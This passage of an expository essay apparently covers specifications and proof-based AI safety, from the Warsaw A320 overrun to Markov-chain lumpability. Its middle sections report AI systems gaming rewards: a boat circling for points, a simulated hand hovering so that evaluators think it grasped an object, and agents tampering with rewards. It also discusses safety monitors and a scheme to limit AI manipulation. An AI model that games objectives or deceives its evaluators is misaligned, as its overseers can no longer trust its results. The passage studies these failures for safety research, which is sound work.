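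Both signals failed because of the way the plane landed. The tower had warned the crew of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, so they added speed and put the right wheels down first to counter a crosswind, but the wind was mostly behind them. Leyman estimates that at 152 knots, about the speed at touchdown, the wings were still carrying 51.5 tonnes, which left only 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing each shock absorber took about 6.3 tonnes. He calculates that even a landing with the wings level would have delayed braking by about four seconds.

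The light load, worn tyres and about 3 mm of standing water also caused the tyres to ride on the water (aquaplane) instead of spinning up. The excess speed helped prevent both conditions from being met, even though they look like backups for each other.

Part of the assumption concerned pilots. By Leyman's calculation, the logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual allowed pilots to add 15 knots for wind shear, which left a margin of 8 knots, while Lufthansa's allowed 20, which left 3. An airline could therefore weaken W by changing its manual, without changing the software. On the day, the aircraft approached the runway 29 knots above its reference speed.

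The braking logic was one of several causes. Leyman calculates that without the delay the aircraft would have stopped after 2,745 metres, just inside the roughly 2,830 metres available. Without aquaplaning it would have needed about 2,350 metres, and at Lufthansa's limits for speed and tailwind it would have needed about 2,225 metres. Höhl and Ladkin (1997) tested each suspected cause by asking whether the later event would still have happened without it. They found many necessary causes, including the earth bank and the runway surface, which the official report described but left out of its conclusions.

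Applying the test from the first section, which is to correct W and look for a new S, shows that the sensors were adequate. On the later A330 and A340, one main leg plus the nose leg counts as proof of landing, and at Warsaw the nose wheel was down about three seconds after the right wheels. The A320's designers had the information they needed but relied on a false assumption about how it would arrive.

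In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin thinks more formal methods would at least have helped crews by giving them a more rigorous description. The flight manual stated that the spoilers extend at "touch down" of the main landing gear, but did not explain there how the computer recognises it. He proposes separate names for a condition in the world and its sensed counterpart, such as "touchdown" and "sensed touchdown", so that the two are not confused. He also found the manual unclear about whether "lever is pushed down" meant the lever's position or the act of pushing it.

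Applying the same discipline to W would have produced the sentence "on the runway, either both legs are compressed or the wheels are turning fast". A specialist in wet runways could have objected to that, but writing the sentence down helps only if such a specialist reads it.

### DNA, human bodies and society

In 2024 Andrew Dickson used a version of Smith's argument against Guaranteed Safe AI and Tegmark and Omohundro's related proposal. He argued that proofs need a fully specified set of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete rule sets that could support strong guarantees about AI in the real world. When engineers used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, they ruled out certain internal faults but proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk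 of failure on Mars missions.

Dickson's main example was DNA synthesis, because Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. He argued that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating the whole body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of one "minimal" cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Nobody could supply the starting data for such a simulation either. When scientists at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the map filled 1.4 petabytes.

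Society is harder still to model. A chatbot's answer might end up in a political speech or in an email to anyone in the world, so anyone trying to prove that the chatbot would not misinform people would not even know whose minds to model.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark meant for a biosafety board, not the machine, to decide which DNA is safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine refuses everything else. This removes the need for a simulated body, since the machine only has to compare a sequence with the list. Safety would still depend on the listed sequences being harmless, including in combination, because a customer might join several permitted fragments into something dangerous. Experts would have to judge that, as they do now. The guarantee would still be useful, but it is much narrower than a guarantee that the machine cannot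 cause harm.

Nora Ammann gave a more general reply. A world model can leave a great deal uncertain, she argued, as long as it is a sound overapproximation, which means that the model allows everything that can actually happen:

actual behaviours ⊆ behaviours the model allows

If a model allows everything the real system can do, and every behaviour it allows is safe, then the real system is safe too. For example, a model of a machine might specify only that its temperature stays below 50 degrees, without predicting the exact temperature. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect a person. This check requires a model of a tiny patch of membrane rather than a whole body, but it would wrongly reject some useful products, such as certain gene therapies.

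This is a good answer to Dickson's claim that guarantees need precise simulation. But someone must still establish the inclusion, which is a claim about the world, not a theorem. The virus check also covers only one route to harm. A test for entry into cells would miss another route Dickson mentioned, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a sequence directly into human DNA.

Warsaw shows both the value of overapproximation and its limit. If the designers had allowed for an aircraft on the runway with neither signal, the proof that the spoilers deploy would have failed, and they would have found the problem on paper. But a model that accepted either signal was already loose, and it still excluded the actual landing.

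Dickson's last objection extends Fetzer's. A proof describes a design, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether a physical machine or an online chatbot matches that design. Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, but acknowledges that people would also have to trust that no one had tampered with the hardware. Authentication makes it harder to substitute a different system, but Dickson is right that physical inspection would have to accompany the proof.

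Dickson also expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models of the world. Progress on proofs has since been very fast. Ammann expected AI assistants to speed up modelling too, but ARIA cancelled its second round of projects on physical systems, which was one place where the speed-up might have shown.

### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests whether a stated property of a program holds on many generated inputs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates overstate what it can do for AI safety. Even small language models have billions of parameters, far too many for existing verification tools to handle usefully. Omohundro largely agrees, but the proposals have a gatekeeper check a proof about each output instead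 of verifying the model itself.

Hatfield-Dodds objects to that design as well. He argues that someone who offers a world model and a proof has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because they must now convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

Ammann replies that every approach to safety, including testing, relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. She is right, but explicit assumptions can still be wrong, so her reply does not settle whether moving the problem into the world model helps.

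Replacing one problem with another helps when the new problem is easier. In the previous section's tank example, engineers replaced a question about a neural network that nobody understood with questions about a gauge and a pump, which they can test. A model of the human body doesn't help in this way, because confirming it is at least as hard as judging whether a particular virus is dangerous. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore defeats only some uses of a world model. Threat modelling is also less of an alternative than he suggests, since engineers need the list of threats to decide which facts belong in W.

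Proponents also rely on a monitor and backup controller. The guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks the condition while the system runs. A monitor can therefore still be useful alongside a guarantee, although Hatfield-Dodds, who likes monitors, has said that they would be pointless if anyone really had a guarantee.

The weakness is that the backup needs a safe action to take, such as stopping a factory pump. At Warsaw, the radio altimeter read roughly zero while the landing signals were absent, so a monitor could have detected the conflict. But it would have had no clearly safe response, because releasing the spoilers is dangerous if the aircraft is flying and holding them in is dangerous if it has landed.

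Hatfield-Dodds has also complained that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to the urgent dangers of general AI to argue that it is important. Ammann concedes much of this. She considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on the actions of individual people, and recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and critical software. Securing those would limit the damage a dangerous AI system could do, but it would not make a general assistant safe to talk to.

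Ammann has a proposal for AI systems that might manipulate the people who read their answers, and it needs no model of human psychology. The gatekeeper would require a proof that an answer is correct and that it is the only correct answer. The system could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. If a task has *k* acceptable answers, the choice can convey up to log₂(*k* + 1) bits, or about 20 bits when *k* is a million. Ammann would accept a limit on this quantity where uniqueness is too strict. The scheme avoids Dickson's question about whose minds to model, but it excludes most of what people ask a chatbot to do. A power grid's schedule might qualify if the specification also included a rule for breaking ties, but medical advice would not, because a doctor can word the same good advice in many ways.

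## The view that optimisation exploits whatever a specification omits

At Warsaw, a gap in the engineers' assumptions led to an accident only because speed, wind and water happened to combine on one landing. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about systems that search for such gaps. Many AI systems are optimisers, which means that they, or the process that trains them, try many behaviours and keep those that score best on a stated objective. An omission that would rarely matter in an ordinary program can then determine what the system does.

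Suppose one behaviour in a million gets a very high score by exploiting a fault in the objective. A programmer who writes a single program without thinking about the score has roughly a one in a million chance of stumbling on the fault. A search that samples ten million behaviours has a 99.995% chance of finding at least one that exploits it, and will then keep it because of its score. (The numbers are invented.)

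Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind point out in *Specification gaming* (2020) that a weak algorithm may stay closer to what its designer wanted because it misses an intricate way to exploit a gap in the specification that a strong one finds. Specifying the task correctly can therefore become more important as algorithms improve.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If an objective depends on only some of the variables an optimiser controls, the optimiser will often set the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. The essay *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* cautions that this is not obvious in every case. An objective might only require variables to take plausible values, which needn't push anything to an extreme. The solvent tank discussed earlier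 had a limit of that kind.

### The boat race and the flipped brick

Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". By April 2020 they had collected around 60 examples. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, an earlier announcement of the list, applies the term only to clear hacks, not to merely poor solutions. The two best-known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward.

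The first is a boat race in the video game CoastRunners, which OpenAI described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. They rewarded it with the game's score, which goes up when a boat hits targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so the targets had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

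In the second case, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red brick on a blue one. When they rewarded only a finished stack, the arm learned nothing, because random movements almost never produce one. So they added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, such as grasping the brick. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017) reports that the arm flipped the brick over because one version of the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. According to Krakovna and colleagues, that version rewarded the height of the brick's bottom face, which the arm could raise just by turning the brick upside down.

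Each reward relied on an assumption about the world. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The brick researchers' published design rewards grasping when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, because they reasoned that only an arm holding the brick could get it there. That assumption is sound if the height is measured at a suitable point on the brick. Once the researchers had corrected their rewards, the arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. Both mistakes were easy to see and did no harm, so the cases are good evidence that gaming happens but weak evidence that it is hard to fix.

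Krakovna and colleagues give another example, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They attribute this to "a failure of abstraction" and not just to a bug in the simulator, because the designer had assumed something false about the simulated physics. Similarly, someone who sets an AI system to manage real traffic might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes.

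Letting people judge the results does not remove the problem. In one experiment, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the human evaluator thought it had grasped the object.

### Ideal, design and revealed specifications

Researchers at DeepMind distinguish three specifications for an AI system. Rudner and Toner (2021) explain them in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* using the example of a robot that moves a mug.

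| DeepMind's term | For the mug robot | Counterpart in this account |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal specification | Move the mug in time without breaking it or anything else | R, the requirement |
| Design specification | A formula that encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement | S, the specification |
| Revealed specification | What the robot does once people use it | Actual behaviour |

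The match is inexact because a reward grades behaviour, whereas the specifications in earlier sections accept or reject it. The scheme also has no separate place for W, the domain assumptions. In the boat race, W would have to include the assumption that only boats that finish get high scores.

*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* places specification gaming in the gap between the ideal and design specifications. It places other failures between the design and revealed specifications, including tampering, in which an agent alters the mechanism that calculates its reward. In ordinary software, a proof that the program meets its specification closes this second gap, but training provides no such proof. DeepMind (2022) describes "goal misgeneralisation", in which an agent trained on a correct specification still learns a different goal and pursues it competently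 in new situations. Repairing the reward is therefore necessary but may not be enough.

### When leaving something out makes things worse

Goodhart's law is an informal version of this view. Its original form, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that a pattern found in past data usually breaks down once people rely on it to control something. When people played CoastRunners, high scores presumably went with finishing the race, but that connection broke once an agent optimised the score. The law doesn't cover when a pattern will break down or how badly.

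*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an exact answer for one model. In this model, people always prefer more of each of several attributes of the world, but a shared constraint prevents all of them from being high at once. The robot's proxy objective includes only some of these attributes, and the robot increases the proxy step by step for as long as it can.

One example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue *a*, quality of engagement *b*, diversity of content *c* and the well-being of the community *d*. Utility is the sum *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and the constraint is *a*² + *b*² + *c*² + *d*² ≤ 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers use *a* + *b* as the proxy. The system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), and no attribute can fall below zero.

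| State (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the optimisation helps. Because the constraint uses squares, when *a* is 1 and *c* is 7, giving up a little diversity frees enough of the shared resource to gain about seven times as much revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one, and after that each gain in revenue is worth less than the diversity given up for it. The proxy rises throughout, so designers who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

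The robot stops only when both omitted attributes have reached their minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens whenever the process converges. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could score higher by lowering it a little and using the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy.

The loss here is small because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. The main theorem concerns cases where they can fall much further. Suppose revenue can rise only if well-being falls by the same amount. The first point of revenue is worth 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, while the first lost point of well-being costs 1, the next 2 and the next 4. After ten points, people have gained slightly less than 1 and lost 1,023. If well-being could fall by only three points, the loss would stop at 7. (This example is also invented.)

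The theorem gives a condition under which optimising every incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. For every level *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, this means that any state too far from the current one is either impossible or bad. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, the robot can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

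The theorem depends heavily on the assumptions that the proxy never changes, that the robot optimises it as far as possible, and that the omitted attributes compete for resources with the included ones. The last assumption is plausible for attention, money and land, but this competition would not reduce something people value that uses none of the same resources. The theorem also doesn't cover a limit like the tank's, because it assumes that more of any attribute in the proxy always raises the score.

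Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the model can help. One is to make the robot leave the omitted attributes alone, so that every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. In the recommender example this is safe but useless, because *a* + *b* is already at 2, the highest it can be with *c* and *d* fixed at 7. It is also hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things.

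The other change is to let people revise the proxy regularly, so that it covers whatever currently matters most for the resources the robot uses. In the example, people would stop the robot at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, doesn't change the world faster than people can react, and lets them change its objective. If it might waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees against a loss.

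### How rarely two rewards are safe against hacking

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider where optimisation ends up. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any improvement in the proxy could be a change for the worse. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions, by expected total reward *J*. A pair of reward functions is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ that they rank in opposite orders:

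*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and raising one reward can never lower the other.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the robot's reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. This reward is unhackable with respect to the owner's, because the omitted kitchen can never outweigh a difference in the other rooms. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. Counting rooms of different value equally can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward that counts them equally is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that reward is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (together worth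 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone.

In these examples the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can instead clean a room with some probability, the proxy that omits only the kitchen and the owner's true reward become a hackable pair. One robot might clean the attic on six days in ten and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic on five days in ten and the kitchen every day. The proxy gives the first robot an average of 0.6 a day and the second 0.5, but the owner gets 0.6 from the first and 1.5 from the second.

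Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If a set of policies contains a policy and all small variations in its probabilities, any two unhackable reward functions must rank every policy in the set identically, unless one of them gives all the policies the same value. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so if those frequencies can vary freely, each reward has a fixed direction in which it increases fastest. Two rewards with the same direction rank all policies alike, but if the directions differ at all, some small change in the frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other.

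Restricting the policies helps only if the restriction is severe. Allowing only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, is not enough, because both sets still allow small variations. But if the set of policies is finite, as with deterministic policies in a finite environment, and the policies do not all behave alike, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. A designer still has to find that partner, and a reasonable guess can easily fail, as the cleaning robot example shows.

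The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts a pair as hackable even if training would never reach the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and that developers had usually been able to avoid hacking with some care. But they also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which training on deliberately imperfect rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

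*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable only if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For example, a reference robot that cleans each room on half of all days earns 1.5. Maximising the reward for the attic and bedroom earns at least 2, while maximising the reward for the attic alone may earn only 1. This definition separates the two proxies even when the robot can act by chance, so it is probably more useful for engineers.

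### Whether more capability turns a loss into a catastrophe

None of these results shows that gaming would be disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses that question for fixed objectives based only on outcomes, as opposed to objectives based directly on actions, such as imitating a person. An outcome-based objective could reward an AI system for curing cancer even if nobody knows how to do it, but it leaves the choice of methods open.

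Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between those of two examples. In the first, a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. In the second, a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective may rearrange the world into something people would hate. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent is safe only if its objective contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

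The result concerns settings where almost all outcomes are nearly worthless to people and the agent knows its environment well. These conditions are plausible for a very powerful system managing an energy grid, one of the paper's examples, but much less so for a boat in a video game. The result supports the general worry about highly capable optimisers but does not show what level of capability is too high.

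### Treating the stated objective as evidence

If no one can write a complete objective, perhaps an agent should not take the written one literally. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) bases its argument for this on contract law. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not mention hurricanes or rotten peas. Economists have long accepted that such gaps are unavoidable, because people cannot foresee every circumstance, describing them all would cost too much, and a court could not verify some of them. The paper argues that rewards for AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons.

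Contracts work anyway because people fill in the gaps. Suppose an agreement pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. She walks around it because she knows that law and custom imply a term against breaking things. A robot with the same reward would knock the vase over. A general rule against disturbing things would not be enough, because if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, nobody would care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to be able to consult the norms of the people around them, as the worker does.

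A simpler lesson from economics is that paying teachers by test results may lead them to neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a designer may do better to weaken or omit a reward that is easy to measure. In the recommender example, that would mean not maximising revenue.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) had already built an algorithm that treats a reward as evidence, in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that a designer picks a reward because it produces good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. The agent can then reason backwards by Bayes' rule:

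P(true reward | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the agent considered each possible reward before seeing the designer's choice.

In one grid-world test, the designer planned for dirt, grass and a target but forgot about lava. Training contained no lava, so she would have stated the same reward whether the true reward penalised lava heavily or ignored it. The agent therefore learned nothing about lava from her choice and remained uncertain about it.

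The agent also has to respond cautiously to this uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut through lava saves 2 points, and the lava may be worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. On average the lava is worth nothing, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut. An agent that plans for the worst case treats the shortcut as a loss of 8 points and goes around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning, and their agent reliably avoided lava in the simple versions of the test.

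Assistance games extend the idea from one stated reward to a continuing exchange. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. This gives the person a reason to teach the robot, which has a reason to learn. Correction may also be useful to the robot, because a person who intervenes gives it information about their shared reward.

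### What the agent has to know already

The main objection is that someone still has to specify a starting point for the inference. If the prior gives the true reward a probability of zero, Bayes' rule leaves it at zero whatever the designer does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this. If their agent saw terrain only as red, green and blue values and considered only rewards that were weighted sums of them, probably none would match what the designer wanted. They also assume a simple pattern of human error, although people may make systematic mistakes. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows for more kinds of reward but still needs a workable prior. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about world models, that the problem has only moved.

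An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid lava, but it will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reply that the agent should use its uncertainty to decide what to ask the designer. This is a good answer to excessive caution, since one question can distinguish gold from lava. Asking also helps with the limit that Marklund and colleagues put on a single message. If a designer sends *k* bits, the resulting objective contains at most *k* bits of information about her wishes, however cleverly the agent interprets the message, but her answers to further questions add more.

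Asking questions does not help when the agent's vocabulary lacks the needed distinction. In a harder version of the lava test, a classifier labelled every square as dirt, grass or target before the agent evaluated it. The classifier was likely to label some lava squares as "target", and the agent did worse. It had no reason to ask about a square that looked like its goal. The patient monitor had the same weakness when a loose sensor and a stopped heart gave the same reading. The remedy therefore works best when designers can list what might matter but don't know how much it matters. Large language models may supply a much broader prior, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to test whether they follow the intent behind an instruction.

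Assistance games also require an accurate model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes that both players know the same prior. The robot must also interpret each action in light of the person's whole strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else, and it can misread her if it is wrong about that strategy.

When a robot serves several people, there may be no single intent to infer. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to such a robot. Someone may exaggerate a preference to pull the robot's choice towards it. The paper studies a game in which people show their preferences by making choices that affect their own payoffs, so misleading the robot lowers those payoffs. It explores how far this loss reduces the incentive to mislead.

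## When a simplified description predicts correctly

In the harder lava test, the agent did worse because its classifier gave some lava squares the same label as the target. A classifier that merged wet and dry dirt would have been harmless if the two were worth the same to the designer. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out when it is safe to merge detailed states. Under their strictest conditions, the coarse description gives exactly the right probabilities. Under looser conditions, the description may be vague, but checking it will not miss an error.

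### The weather in Oz

A Markov chain is a system that moves at random from state to state, where the chance of each next state depends only on the present state. One of the examples that Kemeny and Snell (1976) use in *Finite Markov Chains* is the weather in the Land of Oz:

| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
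| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

An exercise in the book asks the reader to merge rain and snow into a single state, "not nice", and show that the result is still a Markov chain. The merge works because the chance of a nice day is 1/4 after either rain or snow. Knowing whether it rained or snowed therefore doesn't improve a forecast of nice weather.

In general, let P(*x*, B) be the total probability of moving from state *x* to any state in group B. The merged process is a Markov chain, whatever the starting point, exactly when every two states *x* and *y* in the same group satisfy

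P(*x*, B) = P(*y*, B) for every group B.

Mathematicians call a Markov chain lumpable if merging its states in a given way produces another Markov chain. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically destroys the Markov property.

Suppose instead that a nice day follows snow with probability 1/2 rather than 1/4, and that snow follows snow with probability 1/4 so that the row still adds up to 1. The chance of a nice day after a bad one is now 1/4 if it rained and 1/2 if it snowed, so no single probability works for both. Earlier weather also matters now. After a nice day and then one bad day, the chance of a nice day is 37.5%. After a nice day and then two bad days, it is 35%, because the second bad day is more likely to be rain.

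A two-state chain can still use an average. In the long run, a nice day follows about 35.7% of bad days in the altered chain, and a two-state chain with that number correctly predicts that about 26% of all days are nice. That is good enough for planning how many picnics to hold in a year. The average is a poor guide to whether to hold one tomorrow if today is bad, because the actual chance of a nice day is then either 25% or 50%.

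Whether merging states works can also depend on the starting point. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) discusses "weakly lumpable" chains, whose merged version is a Markov chain for some starting distributions but not necessarily for others. For example, suppose the chance of a nice day is zero after rain and 1/2 after snow, and each bad day is equally likely to be rain or snow, whatever the weather was before. For someone who starts on a nice day and then records only "nice" or "not nice", the chance of a nice day after a bad one is always 1/4. The two-state chain is exactly right for that person, but its first forecast is wrong for someone who starts on a day known to be snowy, when the chance is 1/2.

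If exact merging is impossible, approximate merging may be enough. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) defines a chain as ε-lumpable if the probabilities that must be equal for exact merging differ by at most ε. In the altered Oz chain, ε is 1/4, which is too large for a useful forecast. If ε were 0.01, tomorrow's forecast would be off by at most one percentage point, though errors could build up over longer forecasts.

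### Merging states for a decision

Unlike a weather forecaster, an agent can act on the system it predicts. Computer scientists model this with a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of moving between states depend on the agent's action and each action brings a reward. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) extends lumpability to these processes by requiring that, for each action, all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each other group. The paper's algorithm starts from any grouping, such as one that separates states with different rewards, and splits groups only as needed to meet this condition. The resulting relation between states is a form of bisimulation, and an agent can solve the original problem by solving the smaller one formed by the groups.

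An agent that only needs to act well can often merge more states than this. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises their 2006 classification of five kinds of merging, which differ in what merged states must have in common. The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy.

| What merged states must share | Planning in the merged model finds a best policy | Learning by trial and error finds a best policy |
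|---|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of reaching each group, for every action (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but the learned values may never settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the differences with an agent on a small grid. Each state includes the agent's position, a colour and a counter. The agent can raise the colour or the counter, but doing so carries a penalty and doesn't help it collect rewards. Each has 100 possible values, so there are 10,000 states for every square of the grid. The penalty for raising the counter is always 1, so the third kind of merging can ignore the counter, leaving 100 states per square. It has to keep the colour, because the penalty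 for raising the colour is larger when the colour is higher. The fourth kind drops the colour too, since raising it is never the best action, and leaves one state per square. The fifth kind also drops the agent's vertical position, and the agent then plans badly.

A simpler invented example shows why it is not enough for merged states to share only their best action. An agent must choose between two doors. The left door costs 1 coin to open and leads to a room with 10 coins, while the right door is free and leads to an empty room. In both rooms the best action is to pick up whatever is there, so the fifth kind of merging treats them as one room. The doors then seem to lead to the same place, so the agent takes the free one and ends up with nothing instead of 9 coins. The fourth kind keeps the rooms separate because picking up is worth 10 in one and 0 in the other.

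The fourth kind gives the smallest model that still guarantees a best plan, but it is useful for little else. On the grid, it doesn't contain enough information to work out how much worse it would be to raise the colour. If the designer later rewards a particular colour, the agent has to go back to the detailed states.

States rarely have exactly equal values, so *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) relaxes two of the five conditions. Suppose the agent merges states only if the values of each action, under the best policy, differ by at most ε. Let γ be the discount factor, meaning that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Then the agent loses at most

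2ε / (1 − γ)²

compared with the best policy. The argument has three steps. First, merging introduces an error of up to ε at every step, and the discounted sum of these errors is at most ε/(1 − γ). Second, an agent comparing two actions may overrate one by that amount and underrate the other by the same amount, so a single bad choice costs at most 2ε/(1 − γ). Third, the agent may choose badly at every step, which adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

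The bound is useful only when the agent doesn't look very far ahead. Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. If γ is 0.9, the agent can collect at most 10 in total and loses at most 2. If γ is 0.99, it can collect at most 100, but the bound on its loss is 200, which guarantees nothing. The actual loss may be much smaller, since the bound assumes every error adds to the loss.

### Allowing too much instead of too little

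The altered Oz chain has no single correct figure for the chance of a nice day after a bad one, but "between 1/4 and 1/2" is always true. An engineer who wants to rule out a disaster may prefer a range like this to an average. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) developed a general theory of such descriptions for computer programs. An analyser calculates with descriptions that cover every value a variable could have, instead of running the program on each input.

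The simplest useful descriptions are intervals. Suppose a program reads a whole number *x* between 0 and 10 and divides 100 by *x* + 1. The analyser calculates that *x* + 1 lies in [1, 11]. This interval excludes zero, so the division is safe for every input. Next the program copies *x* into *y* and divides 100 by *x* − *y* + 1. The analyser has [0, 10] for both variables, so it calculates [−10, 10] for *x* − *y* and [−9, 11] for the divisor. Because this interval contains zero, the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. The warning is a false alarm, because *x* and *y* are equal and the divisor is always 1. The intervals describe each variable separately, so they don't record that the two are equal.

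The analyser needs an extra technique to handle loops. If a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 1 for as long as it is below a million, the analyser would find [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2] and so on. If the counter had no limit, the analysis would never finish. Cousot and Cousot let the analyser jump to a wider interval, here from 0 to infinity, and then use the loop's test to bring the upper end back to a million.

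The analysis is sound, meaning that its intervals contain every value the program can produce. If a divisor could be zero, its interval would include zero and the analyser would raise an alarm. Nora Ammann's argument for loose world models relies on the same inclusion, but for a program the inclusion follows from the rules of the programming language, so nobody has to establish it by observation.

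An analyser that always returned "any number at all" would be sound but would never prove anything, so the practical problem is to remove false alarms without tracking every detail. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues automated one solution in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), which uses each false alarm to identify the missing detail.

Suppose a program locks a file if the user is saving, does some work, and then unlocks the file if the user is saving. The program must never unlock a file that isn't locked. The first model tracks only whether the file is locked, so in that model each check of whether the user is saving can come out true or false.

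1. A checking program searches the model for an error. It finds a run that skips the lock and then performs the unlock.
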